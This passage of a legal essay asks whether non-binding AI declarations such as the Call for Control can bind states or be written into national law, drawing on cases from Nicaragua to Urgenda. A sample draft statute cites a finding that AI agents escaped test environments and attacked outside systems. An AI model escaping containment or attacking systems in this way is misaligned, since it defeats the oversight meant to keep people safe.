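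The judges also warned that courts must draw such conclusions "with all due caution", and the International Law Commission repeats the warning. The 1970 declaration restated a prohibition that nearly every state had already accepted in the Charter. By contrast, the texts that the United States signed at Bletchley and New Delhi contain no legal rule on testing. The aftermath of *Nicaragua* also gives little reason to expect that custom would restrain a powerful government. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings before the judgment, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

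The case that fits AI best is the 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had passed resolutions for decades declaring their use illegal, and no state had used one in war since 1945. Opponents argued that both facts reflected a legal prohibition. The nuclear powers and several of their allies replied that they relied on deterrence, which involves threatening to use the weapons, and had refrained only because the circumstances for use had not arisen.

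The Court found that states were too divided for a prohibition to exist. Many of the resolutions had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, so they showed deep concern but did not establish acceptance as law. A belief in illegality was emerging, but it conflicted with the continued practice of deterrence. The judges agreed unanimously, as the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* sets out, that neither custom nor treaties specifically authorised the weapons. By 11 votes to 3 they also found no comprehensive ban. (They added, on the president's casting vote, that use would generally violate the law of war, but could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake.)

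The nuclear resolutions were far stronger than anything on AI because they used explicitly legal language, came from the General Assembly, and had the support of large majorities. As with nuclear weapons, a state's restraint does not by itself show that it considers itself legally bound. Fortune reported that the Trump administration has kept frontier models from users under export controls, but the administration gave no sign of believing that international law required this. A future government could release similar models without abandoning any legal position.

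### Whether the United States and China are specially affected

The phrase about specially affected states in *North Sea* could be decisive for AI. If a customary rule cannot form unless both the United States and China take part, the Call cannot have created one, because neither has joined it.

The Commission defines specially affected states as those particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the alleged rule. The two powers clearly qualify. A customary duty to test frontier models would fall first on the governments that can supervise the developers, and lawyers could hardly establish that duty while ignoring what those governments do. But the Commission's example of foreign investment points to a wider group, since it requires examining the practice of states that receive investment as well as those that export capital. Countries that import AI are in a similar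 position to the recipients. Kenya has little influence over how a company trains a model, but it bears some of the risk when Kenyan banks and hospitals use that model.

The doctrine has serious critics. Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, points out that the United States has used it to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful northern states, although neither the Court nor scholars had developed it systematically. The doctrine is attractive to a great power, which has interests almost everywhere and can call itself specially affected by almost any rule. The Commission tries to prevent this by saying that "specially affected" does not refer to relative power. That distinction is hard to maintain in AI, because leading developers are a large part of what makes the two countries powerful.

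Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, accepts the doctrine but wants to use it instead to give the Global South more influence over custom. In the nuclear case, for example, the Marshall Islands never had a bomb, but the United States tested dozens there, and it would be odd to call only the United States specially affected.

Applied to AI, this approach strengthens the position of importing countries, but a general rule would still require American and Chinese practice. The signatories probably could not create a universal duty to test models on their own, nor could the United States and China oblige all other countries to admit untested ones. The signatories could not create such a duty even without the doctrine, because twenty governments are too few and most of them have not yet adopted the practice they recommend.

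A group of states could in principle create a customary rule for themselves. The International Law Commission recognises "particular" custom among a limited number of states, which need not be neighbours if they share a common cause. However, each state in the group would have to accept the practice as law, and the rule would create no rights or duties for other states.

### What a persistent objector has to do

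If a customary duty to test began to form, a state could avoid being bound by becoming a persistent objector. Under the International Law Commission's fifteenth conclusion, it must object while the rule is still forming, state its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. Most states and writers accept this exception, though some lawyers dispute that it exists.

The United States has begun to object. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios totally rejected global AI governance, and President Trump has opposed "globalist regulation". Both statements were clear and public, but they concern international institutions, and a lawyer could argue that neither rejects a national duty to test. The United States also supported testing in the G7's Hiroshima code, which complicates its record because repeated objections must be broadly consistent. It would want to object more specifically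 if a rule seemed likely.

China would be in a weaker position, because staying out of a declaration does not count as objecting to a rule, and its complaint about exclusive groupings was about membership. If a duty to test became customary law now, China would have few recorded objections to support an exemption. It has no urgent reason to record one, because nothing in the record comes close to such a rule, and both powers' refusal would help prevent one from forming.

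A state can also abandon its objection, and the Commission says it then becomes bound by the rule. Some states, for example, opposed extending territorial waters to twelve miles but gave up their opposition as part of a wider bargain over the law of the sea. If an American administration objected today, its successor could still accept the rule, and the United States would then lose its exemption.

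### The United Nations declaration on cloning

The *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* is a test of how an international declaration affects domestic policy in the states that oppose it. Governments had spent several years trying to negotiate a treaty on cloning. Nearly all of them opposed cloning to produce a baby, but they disagreed over cloning embryos for medical research, and the treaty failed. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".

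The United Kingdom voted against the declaration. Its parliament had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, but a regulator could license the cloning of embryos for research. The British representative told the Assembly that the declaration was not binding and would not affect his country's approach to stem cell research. It did not affect that approach, as the regulator continued to license research and a 2008 law allowed some further kinds of embryo research.

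China opposed the declaration on human cloning and the United States supported it, a different split from the one over today's AI texts. Yet Congress has never passed a general federal ban on human cloning, so even a leading supporter did not do at home what it had asked of other states. The declaration had more than four times as many supporters as the Call has signatories, and an international body adopted it by recorded vote. A government that dislikes the testing rule can therefore reasonably expect to ignore the Call just as easily.

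The comparison is limited because the cloning dissenters had voted no and had a settled policy to defend. Japan and India have not voted against anything in the Call, and they might still adopt similar rules for their own reasons.

### Duties that states already have

A better argument for binding states outside the declarations relies on existing international law, which requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. On this view, the declarations help show what reasonable care over frontier AI involves, but they do not create the duty themselves.

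The duty has solid precedent. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and failed to warn the ships, without finding that Albania had laid them. Later cases developed the duty mostly in relation to pollution. The Court's *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (1996), the bilingual text of its nuclear weapons opinion, includes a finding that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states.

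The Court went much further in its advisory opinion of July 2025 on climate change. It held unanimously that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies. The standard of care is demanding and depends partly on scientific knowledge, each state's capabilities, and international standards, which can come from non-binding norms. The Court added that a state outside the treaties has the full burden of proving that its policies satisfy customary law if it does not cooperate with the member states in an equivalent way.

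Nearly all of that reasoning would help the September signatories. If it applied to frontier models as it does to emissions, the United States would have to show that it supervised developers adequately, and the declarations would help define adequacy. The most persuasive texts would be those the outside powers joined, which are the Hiroshima code for the United States and the Bletchley Declaration for both outside powers. The Call would add some weight, but the United States could object that it never agreed to that standard. The Court's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling gives that objection some support. As the International Law Commission recounts, Australia and New Zealand relied on resolutions of the whaling commission, and the Court held that those adopted without Japan's agreement could not establish how the parties interpreted their treaty.

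Environmental law contains something close to a testing rule. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities would have states require prior authorisation for such activities on their territory and base each decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice held that general international law requires an environmental assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, but it left each state to decide what the assessment must contain. A similar duty for AI could require the United States to have models assessed but let it decide how strictly.

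Rules developed for pollution are difficult to apply to software. The 2001 articles cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences", which would exclude much of the damage that an AI system could do, such as stealing data. The climate opinion concerns the environment, and an advisory opinion does not itself bind states. Cyberattacks are the closest comparison, but governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty there at all. In national statements published by the UN in 2021, both the United States and the United Kingdom declined to accept that it was. This weakens the argument, because the duty is supposed to bind one of those two states.

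In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reach a similar conclusion on different grounds. They argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. The right to life requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them, and the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that experts need to show only that extinction cannot be ruled out and would be irreversible, not that it is likely.

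Druzin and colleagues' argument is useful where the evidence of risk is incomplete, as it is for frontier AI, but its legal foundation is less secure. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and the International Law Commission deliberately left the principle out when it began its work on protecting the atmosphere. The right to life has a firmer basis in treaties, but the United States maintains that the main human rights treaty does not apply outside its territory, and China has signed that treaty without ratifying it. Even if the whole argument is accepted, a duty to regulate lets states choose how to do so. The United States could cite its restrictions on releases as compliance, and China could cite its security assessments.

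A claimant would also have to prove serious harm in another country and link it to a government's lack of care. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a poor test case because both the developer and the main victim were American companies. There is also no obvious court to hear the claim, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

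The signatories could also reach the International Court of Justice through the General Assembly, which can request an advisory opinion without the consent of any particular state. It did so on climate after a campaign led by Vanuatu, and the opinion came more than two years after the request. An opinion on AI would not stop a release, but it could clarify whether due diligence covers frontier models and whether it includes testing. A cautious opinion could hurt the signatories, because powers outside the agreement could cite it against them.

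Due diligence is a serious argument that powers outside the agreement already have some obligations, but a weak argument that they must require independent tests before deployment. The duty falls on the country where a developer works, so a Dutch minister who wants to keep an untested model off the Dutch market doesn't need to prove that the United States has broken the law.

### When a government's own promise binds it

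A government can bind itself without a treaty or any agreement from others. In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above the South Pacific, and Australia and New Zealand sued. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced publicly that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that these statements legally bound France because it had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. Other states did not need to accept the statements or give anything in return.

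The Court reads such promises narrowly. When France resumed testing underground in 1995, New Zealand went back to the Court and lost, because the promise had covered only atmospheric tests. In a 1986 border case, the Court refused to hold Mali to its president's remark that he would accept a mediation commission's decision even if the border ran through his capital. It reasoned that Mali and its neighbour could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. The International Law Commission's 2006 guiding principles accordingly require that a binding promise be made in clear and specific terms by someone with authority to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority automatically, while others can have it only within their own fields.

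The Call fails this test despite its signatures, because the leaders mostly ask others to act. Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI in military decisions would also fail, because he is not a foreign minister and was reporting an understanding rather than making a promise. If Trump himself announced that the United States would never launch a major attack without a human decision, and made clear that other countries could rely on this as a legal commitment, his statement might pass.

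A signatory's government could use the same method to restrain its successors. For example, Australia's prime minister could formally promise the other signatories that no frontier model will go on sale in Australia without an independent test, though he has not done so. A later government that dropped the rule could breach international law, since a state may not revoke such a promise arbitrarily. Australian courts would still apply whatever statute was in force.

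## How a government writes a declaration into its own law

A minister who wants the testing rule to bind companies needs a statute, or a regulation made under one, and her drafter has to decide how much that law should rely on the declaration. The drafter can cite the declaration only in the recitals, copy its content into the law, give legal force by reference to either a fixed version or whatever version is current, or let a regulator decide how far to follow it. Relying heavily on the declaration makes the law quicker to write but easier to attack, because opponents can argue that the legislature has handed its power to people abroad whom no local voter elected.

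### Citing the declaration in the recitals

Recitals are the introductory statements in which a legislature gives its reasons. A legislature can easily mention there that 20 governments asked for mandatory testing, and doing so raises no question of delegation because the legislature still writes every operative rule. But recitals create no duties. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it. The drafter also has to describe the declaration accurately, since a developer's lawyer will compare the recital with the Call.

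The United States used this technique against driftnets. In the 1980s fishing fleets hung nets up to 50 kilometres long in the open ocean, where they caught dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with squid and tuna. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by the end of 1992. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but it can only recommend such measures. Less than a year later Congress passed the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, which cites the resolution by number and makes implementing it the policy of the United States.

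The Act's operative provisions do not depend on the resolution. Congress itself defined a large-scale driftnet as one at least 2.5 kilometres long. It told the Secretary of Commerce to identify countries whose vessels still used such nets, closed American ports to those vessels, and required the president to negotiate with each country. If the talks did not succeed within 90 days, the president had to ban imports of that country's fish and sport fishing equipment.

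The statute later bound an American administration that was reluctant to use it. Italian boats kept using driftnets in the Mediterranean, but the Commerce Department declined to identify Italy under the statute. The Humane Society and other groups sued, and in 1996 the Court of International Trade ordered the department to identify Italy. Italy then agreed on measures to end the practice, and the president did not impose the import ban. The groups won because they could sue under the statute, which they could not have done under the resolution alone.

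Governments that sign AI declarations can copy the wording of the US driftnet law more easily than they can reproduce the conditions behind it. The United States had promoted the resolution, had already restricted driftnets by law, and bought enough seafood that an import ban would hurt exporters. Kenya and Moldova have no comparable leverage over AI developers.

### Copying its content into the statute

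Copying a declaration's text into a statute puts the whole rule in one place, where companies can read it and courts can apply it without asking what the signatories meant. The legislature votes on every word, so the delegation objection is again weak, and the rule stays in force even if the declaration is later changed or abandoned. Legislatures regularly borrow from non-binding texts. The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act closely follows one that the OECD revised in 2023, and more than 90 states have based arbitration laws on a model law that a UN commission adopted in 1985.

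Unlike the UN commission's model law, the Call was not written for parliaments to enact. A law that faithfully copied the first request of the leaders who signed it, in the text released by the President of the Republic of Finland, would oblige companies to "develop transparent safety protocols". It would not ban sales by a company that ignored its own protocol, so the drafter has to add that ban.

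Copying a declaration into law also fixes the rule as it stood when the legislature voted. In 1981, World Health Organization member states adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes as a recommendation, by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. About three-quarters of member states have since put at least part of the code into law, including the Philippines in 1986. The Philippine health department later relied on newer WHO resolutions to ban all advertising of formula for children under two, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2007. The court reasoned that the original code bound companies because Philippine law had adopted it, but the later resolutions did not because no legislature had enacted them.

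This is an encouraging precedent for the Call's signatories. Although a major power voted against the code, which had no legal force, most other countries still based laws on it. However, the code was far more specific than the Call, listing the products it covered and the kinds of promotion that governments should prohibit.

### Incorporating a fixed version

A legislature can also point to an outside text without reprinting it, for example by requiring tests "in accordance with" a document published on a particular date. Long technical standards usually enter law this way. Legislators can read what they are adopting, so constitutional objections are mild. American federal agencies may incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, and a later edition has no effect until the agency acts again.

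The main legal difficulty is public access to the documents a law relies on. EU rules on cigarette emissions rely on measuring methods from the International Organization for Standardization, which sells its standards. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the EU could enforce those methods against manufacturers that had access to them, but not against the general public unless it published them in its official journal. The Call is free to read, but evaluators may have to pay for the technical standards they need.

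Neither autumn declaration suits this technique well. No company can comply with or violate a request that UN members explore creating an institution. A detailed test protocol would work much better, and Britain may publish one. In early December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards are detailed enough for an evaluator to apply, another country could adopt a dated edition without waiting for the G20 to endorse it.

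### Following the text as it changes

A dynamic reference adopts an outside text "as amended from time to time". It is attractive for AI because tests can become outdated within months and parliaments cannot vote on every revision. But legislators then approve words that nobody has written yet, which makes the delegation objection most serious for this kind of reference. Ministers negotiate international texts, so a minister could change domestic law by agreeing to new wording abroad.

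Canada and Australia, which both signed the Call, have opposite default rules on whether a regulation can incorporate an outside document as it changes. A Canadian law of 2015 generally allows this if the document remains accessible, and protects people from punishment for breaching a document they could not obtain. In Australia, a regulation cannot do this unless the Act that authorises the regulation allows it. Britain has no written constitution to stop Parliament from delegating lawmaking power, so opponents there would have to defeat a dynamic reference politically.

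American judges have been suspicious of lawmaking by international bodies. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency was bound by decisions made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In those decisions, the treaty's parties set how much of the pesticide methyl bromide each country could still use. A federal appeals court treated the decisions as political commitments, partly because the group's reading would have raised serious constitutional questions about delegating lawmaking to an international body. The court left open whether Congress could delegate such power explicitly. Even those decisions were made under a treaty that the Senate had approved, and the Call was not.

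The Paris Call has an additional problem, because companies signed it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest, and it especially criticized giving such power to private parties with interests of their own. A country that adopted the Paris Call "as amended" would let OpenAI and Microsoft help rewrite a rule that applies to them and their competitors. Neither autumn text has an amendment procedure, so if 15 of the Call's 20 countries endorsed a revised version, a judge might have to decide whether it counted as an amendment.

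The EU found a compromise for accounting standards. A private board writes them, but a new standard binds European companies only after the European Commission endorses it, and the European Parliament and member governments can object. This is slower than a dynamic reference, but a public authority approves each change.

### Leaving the choice to a regulator

A statute can instead let a regulator set tests and require it to consider international standards. Bank regulation is the best evidence that this works. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, states in its charter that its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, including many without a seat on the committee. American regulators adopted it using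 powers over bank capital that Congress had already given them, while the European Community passed legislation.

A British law of 2021 shows how to word the instruction. When the country's bank supervisor makes certain capital rules, it must "have regard to" the Basel Committee's current standards. The supervisor must consider them seriously but can depart from them. This wording largely answers the delegation objection, because a national authority makes the decision under national law. The legislature still has to limit the regulator's discretion. American courts require an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency, a test that has rarely been hard to pass, and the EU's legislators must settle the essential elements of a law themselves.

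The Basel Committee had advantages that AI diplomats lack. Its members were the officials who would apply the standard at home, and the standard set a numerical requirement. The United States and Britain, which had two of the world's largest financial centres, had also reached their own agreement in 1987, which put pressure on the other members to join.

Even the Basel accords have not made governments keep their commitments. American regulators helped negotiate the final part of the Basel III package in 2017 and proposed rules to apply it in 2023. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to rework it. The EU twice postponed its own rules on trading risk, largely to avoid putting European banks at a disadvantage. A regulator with discretion to apply an international standard can also delay until rival jurisdictions apply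 it.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, is promoting a comparable body for AI, a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. On 3 December 2026 he called the need urgent but did not say directly whether governments had agreed to create the board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Until a body like this writes detailed standards, a regulator told to follow international practice on frontier AI will have to write most of the rules itself.

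### The EU code and the laws of Japan and South Korea

Article 56 of the EU's AI Act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to encourage codes of practice for general-purpose models "taking into account international approaches". The Article does not name any approaches or require a code to match them. Officials could draw on the G7's Hiroshima code or the Call when they revise the code of practice, but neither text gives a developer or another government a right to insist that they do.

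Independent experts drafted the current code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter comes close to the testing rule. Developers of the most capable models commit to reporting to the AI Office before putting a model on the market. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test it, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search.

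Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act until European technical standards are available. A company that does not sign must show this by some other adequate means. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

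Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but no major Chinese developer. Staying out did not exempt any company from the Act. A country that built its testing rule this way could let some developers reject its preferred method, because it could still enforce their legal duty.

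Japan's 2025 AI law refers to international norms more directly but gives them less legal effect. Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines in keeping with the intent of those norms. The government can therefore revise its guidelines as international texts change, without returning to parliament. This raises little concern about delegation because the guidelines do not bind companies. The law contains no penalties, and officials can investigate problems and offer guidance but cannot use the law to keep a model off the market.

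South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. These duties do not include an independent test before release. The statute sets the duties and a presidential decree sets the computing threshold, so both would still apply if any international declaration collapsed. The Act treats international norms mainly as something Korea should help shape, and it lets the science minister designate a policy centre to work on establishing and spreading them.

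### Bills in Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom

By early December 2026, nobody in Canada, Norway or the United Kingdom appeared to have introduced a bill citing the Call for Control or the Paris Call, so neither declaration had yet led to a deployment limit in any of the three countries. The absence of bills is only weak evidence about what the declarations may eventually achieve, because the first was less than three months old.

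Canada signed both texts. When it joined the second, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Canada's main proposal on AI, Bill C-34, is older than either text; the government introduced it on 10 June. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the bill would place a duty to act responsibly on companies behind chatbots. One advocate it quotes warned that much would depend on details still to come.

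Norway helped launch the Call and has followed it up mainly through diplomacy and planning. In October the government was preparing an AI safety strategy, according to Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026). In November the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that Norway would make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and his ministry described this as following up the Call (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)).

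The EU is the most likely source of binding duties in Norway. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, so a treaty obliges it to adopt much of the EU's market law. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported in August that a Norwegian law matching the AI Act was not yet in place. If that law is passed before one implementing the Call, frontier developers will have duties in Norway under an Act the EU adopted more than two years before the Call.

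Britain did not join the Paris Call at its launch. The Government of the Netherlands lists Britain among the countries that signed on 9 November, though BetaKit leaves it out. The British Parliament has nevertheless produced the most ambitious proposals. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of any AI system able to damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would also let the government restrict "precursors", resources that could help build such a system.

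Sobel introduced his bill before the leaders published the Call, so the bill cannot have relied on it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 15 September, six days before the Call was published, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to support the bill and the government had called it the wrong approach. Sobel also wants Britain to lead an international coalition for a global ban, so his plan puts the national proposal before the international agreement. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill is unlikely to make much progress without government backing.

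In its November report, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed something much closer to the testing rule, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, would be able to require independent verification of developers' safety claims and to delay or prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from the Institute.

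Because of that division of work, the delegation objection hardly applies. The committee also wants an international convention and has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing one in 2027, but it recommends the domestic powers for the short and medium term. The government has so far put more effort into international work. In December, 10 Downing Street set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency and promised to pass a cyber security bill, but it announced no bill on frontier AI.

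### Two drafts of the testing rule

Suppose a drafter in a signatory country wants the testing rule to rest on the Call. She might write:

> 1. The purpose of this Act is to give effect to the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
> 2. No company may offer a frontier model to the public until a qualified evaluator has tested it in accordance with the Call, as its signatories amend it from time to time.
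> 3. "Frontier model" and "qualified evaluator" have the same meaning as in the Call.
> 4. This Act applies for as long as the Call remains in effect.

A colleague who prefers to rely on domestic findings might write:

> 1. Parliament finds that AI agents have escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, and that developers decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release.
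> 2. No company may offer a frontier model to the public until an evaluator licensed by the Regulator has tested it for the dangers listed in the Schedule, and the Regulator has accepted the results.
> 3. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or one that the Regulator designates because it has comparable capabilities.
> 4. In setting test standards, the Regulator must have regard to relevant international texts, including the Call. If any of these texts changes or lapses, this Act and the standards remain in force.

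The draft that depends on the Call is open to challenge even while the Call remains in place, because clause 3 relies on two definitions that the leaders never wrote. A company could reasonably argue that it cannot tell whether the ban applies to it. If the signatories later replaced "mandatory" with "voluntary", they might remove the ban without any vote in the national parliament. If they abandoned the Call, clause 4 would end the rule, but the date would be hard to establish because the Call has no procedure for ending it. Deleting clause 4 would help only a little, since an evaluator would still have to test "in accordance with" a text that the signatories had abandoned.

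Under the domestic draft, a company would still need the same test and the same acceptance if the Call collapsed. The regulator would have one fewer document to consult. The government would keep its legal power but lose some political cover and some support for its case before a court or trade panel.

The findings in this draft need good evidence, and some already exists. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the British committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance. Recent cyberattacks on government systems in Britain and Canada are less useful, and a careful drafter would leave them out of clause 1 for now. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the British attack suggested the use of AI tools, but the investigation was still under way, and no one has shown that testing a model before sale would have prevented either attack.

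A later parliament could repeal either draft by an ordinary vote. A government without the votes for repeal might still get around the first draft by persuading other signatories to dilute the Call. Under the second draft, it could appoint a regulator who accepts almost any result. Parliament should therefore put a minimum pass mark in the Schedule, where only new legislation can lower it.

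## How courts use non-binding agreements to read existing law

If parliament has not passed a testing rule, a citizen who wants one could ask a court to find that existing law already requires something similar. Courts cannot enforce the Call for Control directly because it creates no legal duties. But many of governments' binding duties, such as the duty to protect life, are vague, and judges must decide what those duties require in a particular case. A text that many governments have endorsed can help them do so. European courts have sometimes given such texts great weight, while courts in North America and Australia have mostly been more cautious.

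### The Urgenda judgment

The strongest precedent is a Dutch climate case. Urgenda, a foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government was working towards a 20% cut across the EU. It argued that it had never agreed to 25% and that the figure had no legal force.

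The judges started from the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds the Netherlands. Articles 2 and 8 protect life and private and family life. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state must take suitable measures when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people. A risk is "immediate" if it threatens people directly, even if the harm is decades away. The Dutch constitution requires judges to apply the Convention, so they did not need a climate statute. The government also conceded most of the facts, including that dangerous climate change was a genuine threat.

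The Dutch government argued that climate change was a global problem and the Dutch contribution small. The Supreme Court answered that each state must do "its part", relying on the UN climate convention and on the principle that states must not harm one another. It reasoned that if a government could excuse itself by pointing to its small share or to other countries' inaction, nobody could hold any government to account. It added that every cut helps, since the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of further emissions before warming becomes dangerous.

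This established a duty but not its size. The court accepted that dividing emission cuts among countries is normally up to politicians, but held that judges can identify a minimum share if states and scientists agree on one clearly enough. Non-binding agreements can be evidence of that minimum when they express "a very widely supported view or insight". The court also told judges to exercise restraint, especially with non-binding texts, and to set a minimum only in clear-cut cases.

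The figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In 2007 it published a scenario for limiting warming to 2°C in which developed countries would cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020. Governments referred to the scenario at their climate conference in Bali that year and endorsed the range at later conferences in Cancún, Durban, Doha, Warsaw, Lima and Paris. These conferences' decisions are generally not binding, but the court treated them as proof of a high degree of international consensus. It used the range to judge whether the Netherlands was complying with the Convention, without claiming that repetition had turned the range into customary law.

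The government objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The court saw no reason why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than the group, and the government had offered none. The government's own record also weakened its case. Until 2011 it had aimed for a 30% cut, and in 2009 a minister had told parliament that developed countries needed to cut 25–40% to stay on a credible path. It then lowered the target without giving a scientific reason and could not show how it would catch up later. At the appeal court's request, the government calculated that cutting emissions in a straight line to its own later targets would have meant a 28% cut by 2020.

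Dutch judges cannot order parliament to pass a law with particular content. The Supreme Court held that this order did not do so, because it set a result and left the government to choose the measures. The judges also required only the smallest cut in the range. The government closed a coal-fired power station early, and Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, although the pandemic helped. The courts had used a non-binding figure to constrain a government that fought the case through three courts. But the Convention already bound that government, which had once adopted a higher target.

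### Common ground among European states

The Dutch judges took their method from *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2008. A union of Turkish municipal employees had made a collective agreement with the council of Gaziantep on pay and working conditions. In 1995 Turkey's Court of Cassation held that the union had never acquired legal personality. That made the agreement void, and employees had to repay what they had gained from it.

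Two of the union's members relied on Article 11 of the Convention, which protects the right to join a trade union but does not mention collective bargaining. Another treaty, the European Social Charter, does mention it, but Turkey had not accepted the relevant articles when it ratified the Charter. The Turkish government argued that judges could not use interpretation to impose obligations it had declined.

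The Strasbourg judges rejected this argument. In the judgment, which lagen.nu reproduces, they said that when looking for common ground they had never distinguished between texts according to whether the respondent state had signed or ratified them. It was enough that the texts showed a continuous development in international law, or in the domestic law of most member states, and "common ground in modern societies" in a precise area. They noted that they had already used recommendations by European ministers and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, neither of which was binding at the time. In an earlier case against Turkey, they had relied on an environmental treaty that Turkey had not signed.

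The judges unanimously found a violation. They departed from their own 1970s case law by treating collective bargaining as an essential part of the right to join a union (ECHR Blog, *clarification of trade union rights*, 2008).

This method is one of the few ways a court could use an AI declaration against a government that never signed it. Britain and France are parties to the Convention but did not sign the Call. A claimant could still cite the Call against either government, which could not rely solely on the fact that it had not signed.

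The common ground in *Demir and Baykara* was much firmer than anything on AI. All the Convention states recognised public servants' right to join a union, and the vast majority let them bargain collectively. The text in the European Court of Human Rights' *Reports of Judgments and Decisions* (2013) also lists labour conventions that Turkey had ratified, including one on collective bargaining that it had accepted in 1952, so Turkey had already agreed to much of what the judges required. Only 20 countries signed the Call, several of them outside Europe, while the Convention has 46 member states. Few of those 46 require an independent test before a frontier model goes on sale, so judges would find it hard to identify common ground on that point.

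The Strasbourg court's leading climate judgment was also more cautious than *Urgenda* about setting emissions targets. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the court held that Switzerland had violated Article 8, partly because the country had set no overall limit on its future emissions and had missed an earlier target. But the court did not order a specific percentage cut in emissions, and left Switzerland to choose its measures under the supervision of other European governments. The judgment therefore gives more support to requiring a serious policy on a serious risk than to letting judges specify that policy.

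### Why the order against Shell did not last

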